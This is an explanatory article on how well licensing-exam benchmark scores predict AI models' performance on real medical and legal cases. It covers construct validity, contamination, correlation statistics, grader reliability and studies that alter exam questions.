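# Exam questions and real cases: what test scores say about AI in medicine, law and software

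## What exams and real cases each measure

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers and academic researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The exams people take to enter a profession are a convenient source of tasks for testing professional skills. In medicine, the most common benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Models are also tested on the bar exam for law and on short programming problems with known solutions for software.

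Models now score near the top on much of this material. Professional work differs because records are incomplete, patients and clients leave things out, and other people have to accept the result. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks written by clinicians. Each task provided clinical tools and a patient to question, though the patient was simulated. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, reached up to 90.7% diagnostic accuracy but succeeded on fewer than 30% of the tasks when the rest of the encounter also counted.

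An exam-style question supplies every fact needed to answer it and has one accepted answer. A vignette is a short case description that an expert has written or edited, with the relevant facts already selected. A real case comes from practice, and may be a patient record, a court judgment or a bug report. Researchers often clean up real cases before giving them to a model, so some are closer to practice than others.

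### One kidney stone, twice

*Step3 Sample Items* (2021), a set of practice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), includes a question about a 30-year-old man who comes to the emergency department with renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone. The question provides his history, which includes passing what he calls gravel in his urine, and his urine test results. It also describes a normal x-ray and an ultrasound showing a 4-millimeter stone low in the right ureter, with no sign that urine is backing up behind it. His pain responds to medication. The candidate must choose the most appropriate next step, besides intravenous fluids, from a list with "only ONE BEST answer."

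When the same man walks into an emergency department, he says that his side hurts. Nobody has called it renal colic yet, and other conditions can start the same way. He mentions the gravel only if someone asks, a doctor has to order the ultrasound, and the results arrive one at a time. The exam text also omits his temperature. A candidate can infer that he has no fever, because a fever would change the answer and the writer would have mentioned it. In the clinic, a missing temperature means that nobody has taken it, and a fever with a blocked ureter is an emergency.

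Exam writers leave things out on purpose. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) tells them to include only the information necessary to answer. The item-writing guide on the website of UCNS, a certifying body for neurological subspecialties, has a similar rule: the candidate should be able to answer from the vignette and the closing question alone. These rules are sensible for a fair exam, but they mean the writer has already done part of the doctor's work. Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA vignettes with notes from a large academic medical center and found many more medical concepts in the notes, a lot of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. The doctor therefore has too much information, but also lacks some facts that a sound answer needs. Someone has to ask for those facts, look them up or flag that they are missing.

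A doctor must also write a plan without a list of answers to choose from. On the exam, the right answer is printed on the page, and a candidate who cannot work it out can still rule out some of the others. When Alaa and colleagues increased the number of answer choices in MedQA, every model they tested did worse.

That makes grading harder. A computer can check a letter against an answer key, but grading a plan requires an expert's judgment, a rubric (a list of points that graders check in an open-ended answer) or an automatic grader (software tests or another AI model that scores answers in place of a human expert). Each of these can be wrong. In practice, the patient's outcome is what matters in the end, and it also depends on decisions other people make after the advice is given.

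In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) sort the differences between testing and use into two groups. The first concerns the task, such as whether a doctor or a patient writes the query, and whether the exchange is one message or a conversation. Better benchmarks can reproduce these conditions. The second concerns what follows: whether the user acts on the advice, and whether a stand-in measure such as expert approval tracks patients' health. No benchmark can settle these questions without data on behavior and outcomes. When Raman and colleagues applied this division to an Oxford trial of chatbots with members of the public, each group accounted for about half of the gap between testing and use.

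Exam scores can also reflect contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that contamination can let a model reach an unrealistic score from memory. The kidney-stone question comes from a public document, and USMLE's *Step 2 CK Sample Test Questions* has more than 100 others online. Hospital notes are usually private, but court judgments and many bug reports are public, so real cases can be contaminated too.

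*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of contamination, meaning test questions that appear in a model's training data, but still concluded that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence. It cites guessing strategies and biases in how models choose among the options.

### What a licensing exam says about a person

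Licensing boards rely on the exam, even though it leaves out so much, largely because it is one check among several. An American doctor also needs a medical degree and works under supervision as a resident. The exam has to establish that the doctor has the knowledge, while teachers and supervisors can see whether the doctor takes a proper history or notices that a patient is getting worse. The score is also some indirect evidence of practical skill, because most people who know enough medicine to pass learned it in places where they met patients.

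A model can acquire the knowledge without the rest, because it learns largely from text and exams test much of what is in that text. Oranje (2023), who directs assessment programs at the organization that develops the main US bar exams, wrote that he was disappointed GPT-4 did not get a perfect score on the multiple-choice part, given how much expertise a model can draw on. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for models as for people. They might, but someone needs to test whether they do.

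For human doctors, researchers have found a real but small link between exam scores and patient deaths. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, matched the licensing exam scores of 1,744 doctors to 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. The patients had one of five conditions, including heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. After adjusting for characteristics of patients, doctors and hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) went with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is about 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The difference is worth having across a health system, but it is little help in judging any one doctor.

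The same analysis attributed about 5% of the variation in mortality to doctors and 12% to hospitals, so exam scores could explain little of it. The study is observational, and several of its authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which makes the exam.

The evidence from law is weaker still. In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues compared the first-time bar exam scores of 524 new lawyers in Nevada with ratings of their work from supervisors, peers and judges. Judges rated lawyers about 4% higher for each additional standard deviation in score, supervisors rated them about 2% higher, and peers rated them no higher. Of the 84 lawyers who had failed on their first attempt, about half later received ratings at or above the average. However, the lawyers nominated their own raters. Everyone in the sample also eventually passed, so the study cannot show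 how people who never passed would have performed, and the exam is mainly meant to keep those people out.

Two of the researchers, writing in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), called the relationship "negligible, although positive." They also described law as the only profession or trade in the country that requires no training or apprenticeship before practice. The bar exam therefore has to do more on its own to establish that a new lawyer is competent, which matters when comparing lawyers with models. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, argue that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate. In May 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court approved a new licensing exam that includes supervised work with clients, as Weatherford reports in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization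 for Real-World Lawyering* (2025).

### Construct validity

Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades. They cannot measure intelligence or depression directly, as they can height, so they infer it from answers to questions. They then have to ask whether the test has construct validity, which means that it measures the trait, or "construct", its makers say it measures. For MedQA the construct might be medical knowledge or skill in diagnosis, and a high score could be good evidence of medical knowledge but poor evidence of skill in diagnosis.

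*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources.

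The reviewers use AIME, a mathematics contest, to show what can go wrong with borrowed exams. AIME forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The kidney-stone question has a similar weakness, because its writer supplied an ultrasound that a doctor would have had to order.

The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses the more realistic tests of the past two years and many of those AI companies build for themselves. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Still, the reviewers required only a reasoned argument that a benchmark was valid, and nearly half of the benchmarks' makers did not offer one.

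### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether exam scores predict performance on real cases depends on which of three measures we use. The level gap is the difference between a model's exam score and its score on real cases. Rank agreement is the degree to which models that do better on exams also do better on real cases. Case-level prediction is the degree to which we can use a single model's success on an exam subject to predict which real cases it will succeed on.

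The first two can come apart completely, as some invented scores show.

| Model | Exam score | Real-case score | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| D | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| E | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| F | 93 | 50 | 43 |

Models A, B and C rank in the same order on the exam and on real cases, but their exam scores are much higher than their real-case scores. A hospital choosing among them could safely pick the one with the best exam score, though it would be unwise to expect 95% from it on real cases. For D, E and F, exam scores predict neither the real-case scores nor the ranking, and the model with the highest exam score does worst on real cases.

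Researchers usually summarize such patterns with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when the two measures have little or no linear relationship. For A, B and C the correlation is 1, despite the 45-point gap, because the coefficient does not depend on the level of the scores. For D, E and F it is −0.5. Among human doctors, *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* cites a national study of emergency medicine by Hamstra and colleagues (2021) that found correlations of 0.02 to 0.12 between one part of the licensing exam and supervisors' ratings. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is less than 1.5% for even the highest of these correlations.

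A high correlation between benchmarks can also be less informative than it looks. Kearns found that model size dominates scores across tests, so much so that statistical attempts to isolate separate abilities mostly measured size. If a study includes both tiny and very large models, the large ones will probably do better on both exams and real cases. The resulting correlation does not help someone choose among three leading models whose exam scores are within a few points of one another.

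Alaa and colleagues tried to test this on real data. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each question to 10 physicians' notes whose treatment plan included the same drug or diagnosis. Seven models, all now several generations old, answered both. Every model scored lower on the notes. GPT-4 fell from 71% to 28%, and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, fell from 54% to 48%. The models' ranking also changed, and the correlation between the two sets of scores works out at about −0.06, effectively none. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which makes its low score hard to interpret, but without GPT-4 the correlation is still only about 0.2.

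For several models, exam answers predicted performance on individual cases better than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They calculated how often a model was right on the notes when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and found this little better than its overall accuracy. But the overall figure already includes those cases, so it is more informative to compare them with cases where the model got the exam question wrong. If both figures cover the same questions, one model, Biomerge, was right on 49% of the notes after a correct exam answer and about 19% after a wrong one. The difference is more than 25 points for four of the seven models, but about 3 for GPT-4. Even the models with large differences failed on about half or more of the notes matched to questions they had answered correctly. The matching is also rough, since two patients on the same drug may pose quite different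 problems.

Any of these scores can vary by chance, because a test is only a sample of the questions its makers could have set. The standard error measures roughly how much, and equals √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 95% on 100 questions, that is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the true figure will usually lie within two standard errors of the score. The exam scores of D, E and F (95, 94 and 93) are therefore indistinguishable on a test of that length, so their order is not meaningful. Their real-case scores of 40% and 60%, with 100 cases each, have standard errors of about 5 points, which is too small to explain a 20-point difference.

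The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten patient notes matched to the same exam question are not, because a model that lacks the relevant drug knowledge will tend to get all ten wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. A small standard error also does not make a test more realistic. Ten thousand kidney-stone questions would measure a model's exam score very precisely, even if none of them included a patient whose temperature had not been taken.

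## From the bar exam to real court judgments

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score has held up better than the ranking against other test takers.

### GPT-4's 297 points

Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours and has three parts. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Six essay questions are worth another 120 points, and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents, are worth the remaining 80. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273.

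In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts of the bar exam, and it scored 297 points. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while students on the examiners' practice platform averaged 68.0% and an early version of ChatGPT scored 49.2%. GPT-4 did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%). OpenAI checked its training data for the questions and reported finding none, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the results, although the company ran the check itself.

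The written parts are harder to judge. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, agreed on grades that averaged 4.2 out of 6 for both the essays and the practical tasks. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from state bars, which the bars describe as neither average nor perfect. Official graders use a detailed point sheet and first grade the same set of essays blind, to check that they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues also converted 4.2 out of 6 directly to 70% of the available points, whereas the examiners scale essay grades to match the spread of the multiple-choice scores. The researchers gave GPT-4 each essay question in pieces, lightly reworded, because it then wrote more detailed answers.

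These shortcuts make the essay score uncertain, but GPT-4 probably still passed. Its total score was 27 points above 270, the most common pass mark.

The practical tasks are the part of the exam closest to legal work. They come with their own facts and fictional law, and candidates have to set aside what they know of the real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on these tasks than on the essays, but it scored about the same and mostly kept to the materials in the file. In the study below, more recent models had difficulty keeping to the facts of real judgments.

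### The 90th percentile

The ranking had a weaker basis. It appeared only in a footnote to the study's March 2023 draft, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish the distribution of total scores, so the researchers used a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois.

Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. On recent Illinois exams, 68% of candidates passed in July and 43% in February. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) reports a national mean score of 131.2 on the multiple-choice part in February 2026, and TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports 140.7 in July. GPT-4 scored 157 on this part, about 26 points above the February average and 16 above the July average.

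Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalculated the percentile against several comparison groups. He took the score of 297 or 298 points as given.

| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on the written parts |
|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | about 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
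| First-time takers who passed | 48th | 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers and changes only the group of people they are compared with. The last step narrows that group from all first-time takers to those who passed. Under Martínez's assumptions, about 30 of every 100 first-time takers fail by scoring below 270. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including those 30, so it outscores only 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46%. (Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his summary and the 45th in his detailed results.) The drop is steeper on the written parts, where GPT-4 outscores 42 of the 100 and therefore only about 12 of the 70.

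The original researchers told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared. Neither point addresses the objection that most February candidates have failed the exam before.

Martínez's figures also have weaknesses, because he had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution and he relied on essay grades that he doubted. He calculated that GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on the written parts if it deserved nine points fewer on them.

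Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez favored ranking GPT-4 against first-time takers, or against people who passed if the aim is to compare it with lawyers. Even then, a percentile on this exam is an odd measure of ability, because candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark. In New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares them to recruits who need to run a mile in seven minutes and have no reason to train to run it in six.

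Newer models score well above GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that three general-purpose models of early 2026 each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions, or got roughly 88% to 94% right. Descrybe, which sells a competing product, says its own system missed none. According to NCBE (2026), ten jurisdictions were to switch to a new version of the exam in July 2026, and 50 plan to do so by July 2028. The new version has a different scale, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing scores across the two, so a new model's total on it won't be directly comparable with GPT-4's 297.

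These figures all compare a model with people who took the same exam. To find out whether exam scores predict performance on real cases, researchers have to test the same models on both.

### Exam questions and judgments side by side

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEGALSCOPE* with 28 "model groups". Each group is a model at a particular setting, so GPT-5.5 counts twice, at high and medium reasoning effort. The models range from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5.

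The exam track has 861 questions, of which 603 come from the United States, 94 from China, 86 from the United Kingdom and 78 from Australia. Some are multiple-choice questions that also ask for a short explanation. An automatic grader compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it 0 to 4 points, which Han and colleagues multiply by 25 to get a score out of 100.

The case track starts from 56 Chinese court judgments. The researchers removed names and other identifying details, and practicing lawyers reviewed the material. The researchers then split the judgments into 138 legal issues and wrote two prompts for each, for a total of 276. In one, the model has to argue that the court handled the issue correctly, and in the other, it has to argue against the court. A model that has only learned which facts tend to go with which outcomes could do well on one prompt but should struggle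 with the other.

For each prompt, the model writes two paragraphs. The first summarizes the relevant facts and the dispute, and the second applies the law. The model cannot search for anything and does not see which laws the court cited. The automatic grader then gives 0 to 4 points for each part of a rubric:

- Citation relevance: whether the law cited addresses the issue, and whether the answer explains what it is cited for.
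- Constraint extraction: whether the answer keeps to the assigned side, the facts supplied and the other instructions.
- Argument validity: whether the conclusion follows from the law and the facts.

The case score is the average of the three, again out of 100.

One issue comes from a medical malpractice suit in which the plaintiff thought an expert's appraisal of the treatment was unfair and asked for a new one. The court refused. In the supporting prompt, the model has to defend the refusal. A good answer would explain that Chinese rules of evidence allow a new appraisal only on certain grounds, such as a serious procedural violation or a clear lack of basis, and that disliking the result is not enough.

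Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, cited a relevant rule and built a usable argument on it. But it also wrote that the appraisers had reviewed all the outpatient and emergency records and the electrocardiogram material, and had analyzed causation item by item, none of which was in the prompt. The grader gave it 4 points for citation, 1 for constraints and 3 for argument, which converts to 67 out of 100. The average case score in the study is 73, so this answer scored only six points below average despite inventing evidence, which would get a lawyer into serious trouble in a court filing.

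These cases are real, but the prompts simplify them. Han and colleagues wrote a background summary for each one, and the judge had already identified the issues that mattered. Unlike a lawyer with a full case file, the model does not have to reconcile conflicting documents or detect that one is missing. In this respect the prompts resemble vignettes. The prompts also cover only one country's law, and more than half concern torts or contracts.

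### How well the exam ranks the models

Across the 28 groups, exam scores and case scores had a correlation of 0.817 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.93). The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models on each track, was 0.708 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.89). Both figures are uncertain because there are so few models, but the rank correlation is still much higher than the near-zero correlation Alaa and colleagues found between medical exam questions and hospital notes.

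The average scores were almost identical, at 72.6 on exams and 73.0 on cases, but this doesn't establish that there is no level gap in law, because the case scores depend heavily on how the rubric is worded. Han and colleagues tried three versions of the rubric on the same 200 answers. The automatic grader gave an average of 76.8 with the first version, 56.3 with a stricter one and 71.3 with the final one, which was reasonably close to the 75.5 that a lawyer had given those answers. Rewording the rubric could therefore create or remove a gap of 15 or 20 points without any change in the models.

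Some models ranked very differently on the exams and the cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash came third on the exams but tied for fifteenth on the cases, while GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, rose from a tie for tenth to third. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exams, but the newer Grok 4.5 scored 10 points higher on the cases.

Much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between weak and strong models. Thirteen of the 28 groups scored above 74 on the exams, and these are the ones a law firm would be most likely to consider. The paper does not report a correlation for these 13, but calculating it from the published scores gives about 0.24. Without GPT-5.5 High, which came first on both tracks, the correlation among the other 12 is about −0.03.

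Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. A correlation depends on how widely the members of a group differ, as well as on how closely the two measures are related. Exam scores in the full group run from 45.6 to 88.0, a difference large enough to show up on almost any test. Among the top 13, they run only from 74.4 to 88.0, so other influences on the case scores can easily hide the trend. The Nevada study of new lawyers had a similar problem because everyone in it had eventually passed the bar exam.

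A standard formula estimates how far the correlation should fall for this reason alone:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group (0.817), and u is the standard deviation of exam scores in the selected group divided by that in the full group (4.9 points against 9.5, or about 0.52). The formula predicts a correlation of 0.59 in the selected group. It assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every exam score. If that is roughly right, restriction of range explains a good part of the fall to 0.24 but not all of it. The rest could be chance, because a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.24 among 13 models runs from about −0.36 to 0.70. It could also come from the grader.

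Weak models can also inflate a correlation. Han and colleagues compared 14 models' case scores with their results on C-Eval, a general test of knowledge in Chinese, and found a correlation of 0.808, close to the 0.831 for the Chinese legal exam. When they removed LLaMA 3.1 8B, the C-Eval correlation became −0.522, while the legal exam correlation fell to 0.616.

In the main results, scores on the 94 Chinese exam questions had a correlation of 0.788 with scores on the Chinese cases, slightly lower than the 0.813 for questions from the three English-speaking countries. The Chinese set is much smaller, so it measures each model less precisely. Still, the result suggests that the exams mostly reflect general ability, or the model size that Kearns found behind many benchmark scores, rather than a model's command of the relevant law.

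The study provides little evidence about case-level prediction because the exam questions and the cases do not cover the same legal rules. Its closest comparison used 243 exam questions and 76 prompts, all on torts, for 20 models. The correlation was 0.807 and the rank correlation 0.554, so matching the subject did not make exam scores more predictive.

### How the answers fail

Models did worst at choosing the right law. Citation relevance averaged 66.9, compared with 72.6 for argument validity and 79.3 for constraint extraction, and citation scores were below argument scores in all seven areas of law. This makes sense because an exam question often signals which rule it is about, while here the model had to find the rule itself. Two lawyers who scored a sample of the answers also marked citations an average of 5 points lower than arguments. That difference was not statistically significant,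 since the sample covered only 10 prompts.

Han and colleagues used the grader's notes to identify five common types of failure. In a citation mismatch, the answer cites law that is irrelevant, outdated or too broad for the point. Command R+, an older model, relied on generic contract law in one case and added a requirement about after-sales service that the law did not support. A condition omission leaves out something the rule requires, such as fault or causation. Fact extrapolation means adding facts that are not in the record, as Qwen3 235B did with the appraisal. In stance drift, the answer moves away from the side it was supposed to argue. A conclusion jump goes from an abstract rule to a result without applying the rule to the facts.

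Most of these answers cite plausible rules and read well, so the failures are hard to spot for anyone who does not know the record. Exams with a reference answer may not reveal them either, because someone who adds an unnecessary assumption can still reach the expected conclusion and get full marks. In litigation, however, the opposing lawyer will ask where the assumed fact came from.

### Whether the grader agrees with lawyers

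All the case scores so far come from an automatic grader based on GPT-5.5. To check it, Han and colleagues asked human reviewers to score the 28 groups' answers to 80 exam questions. Two practicing Chinese lawyers who had not helped build the benchmark scored the answers to 10 of the case prompts. Neither saw the models' names or the automatic scores.

The correlation between the automatic and human scores was 0.910 on individual exam answers but 0.312 on individual case answers, where the two shared only about 10% of their variance. Averaging each model's scores cancels some of the random error and raises the correlation on cases to 0.703, but the rank correlation between the averages is still only 0.459.

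The lawyers did not always agree with each other either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the part of the rubric. On the case track, 96% of answers got 2, 3 or 4 points for argument validity, and this narrow range may also lower this correlation. When the grader scored 200 answers five times each, only 45% of them got the same mark for constraint extraction every time. Han and colleagues had also revised the rules for that part of the rubric after the lawyers finished, so the lawyers and the grader applied slightly different standards.

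The more worrying possibility is that the grader favors its own family of models. The grader gave GPT-5.5 High 92.8 on the cases, its highest score, while the lawyers gave the model 77.9 and ranked eight other groups above it. Those two scores cover different numbers of prompts, but the pattern is similar when both are limited to the lawyers' 10 prompts. On those, GPT-5.4 Mini got 91.7 from the grader and 76.7 from the lawyers, while Gemini 3 Flash got 70.8 from the grader and 82.5 from the lawyers.

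This may be a preference for a familiar style, which Han and colleagues acknowledge is not removed by hiding the models' names. But OpenAI's models may also be better at following detailed instructions, and the grader checks this more strictly than a lawyer would. The grader also overrated some models from other companies, including Qwen3 235B, so self-preference cannot be the whole explanation.

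The choice of grader affects the main finding. The table below shows the correlation between exam and case scores for different combinations of graders. All the correlations except the first are recalculated from the published scores.

| Exam scores from | Case scores from | All 28 groups | Without LLaMA 3.1 8B | Top 13 on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader | Automatic grader | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
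| Automatic grader | Lawyers | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Human reviewers | Lawyers | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

In every row, the exam separates weak models from strong ones fairly well. Among the top 13, the correlation between exam and case scores depends on who does the grading. It is 0.61 when lawyers score the cases, close to what the narrower range of scores alone would produce, and 0.30 when human reviewers also score the exams. The lawyers' scores also move Gemini 3.5 Flash from a tie for fifteenth to fourth. The lawyers read only 10 prompts and the reviewers 80 questions, so these figures are imprecise. A firm choosing among leading models could reasonably use exam scores to draw up a long list, but it would need to test the candidates on its own work before picking one.

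More grading by lawyers would help, but lawyers often grade the same answer differently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveys research on the grading of written legal answers. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. On a German practice exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.5 points apart on average. An automatic grader that disagrees with one lawyer may therefore be no worse than a second lawyer, but one that disagrees with the average of a large panel is probably wrong.

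Automatic graders do better when an expert has written a rubric for the specific task. Nagl describes a study of 205 student scripts from four American law school exams, in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80. When GPT-5 had the professor's rubric, the correlations rose to 0.78 to 0.93. But such rubrics take a lot of expert time. Each item in PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practice tasks, took about three hours. The rubric for the Chinese judgments is a compromise that takes less work. It has the same three parts for every case, but the grader also gets the relevant law and a note on the core issue.

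A grader whose scores correlate well with the lawyers' could still score everyone too high and pass candidates who should fail, and a detailed standard does not always prevent this. Nagl reports on a Polish study that used the exam for the country's public procurement appeals board, in which candidates write a judgment. An AI grader had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental legal errors.

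## Medical exam questions, altered and replaced

Leading models now answer about 95% of medical licensing questions correctly. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on two editions of the Japanese exam. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026. The best two on MedQA, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, both scored 94.7%, while the study's figure for human experts is 87%.

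A model could reach such a score by using medical knowledge, remembering the questions, or recognizing the right answer among the wrong ones. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have altered the old questions and built new tests from cases too recent to be in a model's training data.

### "None of the other answers"

Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers." A clinician then checked whether the new option was the only right choice, and 68 questions passed. The check was needed because many exam questions ask for the most appropriate step on a list, so the second-best option may be a reasonable answer once the best is removed.

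*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes a question about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually corrects itself, so the right answer was "Reassurance." The altered version drops that option and includes "None of the other answers." Suppose the remaining options are a brace, a cast and surgery. A model can still answer correctly by inferring that the foot needs no treatment and rejecting all three. But if it has only learned to associate this description with reassurance, it may choose the mildest treatment.

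Bedi and colleagues asked six models to reason step by step, and all six did worse on the altered questions. The drops below come from The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, and the last column expresses each drop as a number of questions.

| Model | Drop in percentage points | Net loss out of 68 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
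| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 | 26 |

(Dolan's figures for GPT-4o and Claude differ, at over 25% and over 33%.) DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. With so few questions, the size of each drop is uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1, a 95% interval runs from about 2 to 16 points, and it is wider if some of the model's answers also changed from wrong to right.

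Bedi and colleagues concluded that a system whose score falls from 80% to 42% "would be unreliable in clinical settings," as quoted in PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* That may be true, but the experiment does not show why the models' scores fell.

### What a drop can mean

*None of the Others* (2025) presents this kind of swap as a general technique for distinguishing reasoning from memorization, but a drop in score has at least three possible causes. The model may have memorized the original question and its answer. It may recognize a right answer but be unable to rule out every wrong one. Or it may know the medicine but avoid "none of the other answers" regardless of the question.

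Researchers could separate these causes with a few controls. They could make the same swap in newly written questions. If a model loses just as many points on those, its memory of the old questions cannot be the reason. Trying the swap on questions so easy that the model's knowledge is not in doubt would expose a bias against choosing "none of the other answers". Adding that option as a wrong answer, with the right one still on the list, would catch a model that picks it too often. Doctors should also take the altered questions, since they would probably lose points too, because ruling out every answer on a list is harder than spotting one good one.

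Lasik and colleagues made the same swap in Polish medical exams on a much larger scale. After the swap, the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33% to 61% on the Polish version of the final exam for medical graduates but fell from 63% to 20% on the English version. Medical knowledge cannot explain these opposite changes. Lasik and colleagues attribute them to the model overusing the "none" option in Polish.

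Most models' scores fell in both languages. Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest of the 21, went from 89% to 57% on the English version. Llama 3.3 70B went from 83% to 14%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The same model lost only 38 points in Bedi's experiment, but that experiment used different questions and a different procedure. Lasik and colleagues allowed only a letter as an answer, while Bedi and colleagues let the models reason first.

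The score drops on the Polish questions may also be inflated. Software selected the questions by their wording, and no clinician confirmed that "none" was the correct answer to each one. In Bedi's study, 32 of 100 questions failed that check. If even half that share of the Polish questions were unsuitable, they could account for a good part of Qwen's 32-point loss.

Memorization looks like a weaker explanation for the Polish results. Lasik and colleagues gave six models a quiz to detect whether they had been trained on particular exam questions. They estimated contamination for Llama 3.3 at about 18% for the 2015 exams and between 13.5% and 18% for the 2026 exams. Meta released Llama 3.3 in 2024, so it cannot have been trained on the 2026 questions, and most of the 2026 estimate must be background error.

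### Newer models and altered questions

The models in Bedi's experiment are now about two years old. Later studies found that newer models still lose points when the questions change, but none of the studies below repeats the experiment on the strongest models of late 2026.

*MamaBench* (2026) changes clinical details in cases from maternal and child health. The score of GLM-5, a Chinese model from 2026, fell from 54.8% to 27.2% after the changes. GPT-4o diagnosed 77.4% of the original cases correctly, but got nearly two in five of those wrong when the details changed. Handling these changes is closer to a clinical skill than choosing "none of the other answers," because a doctor has to notice when one finding makes a familiar diagnosis wrong.

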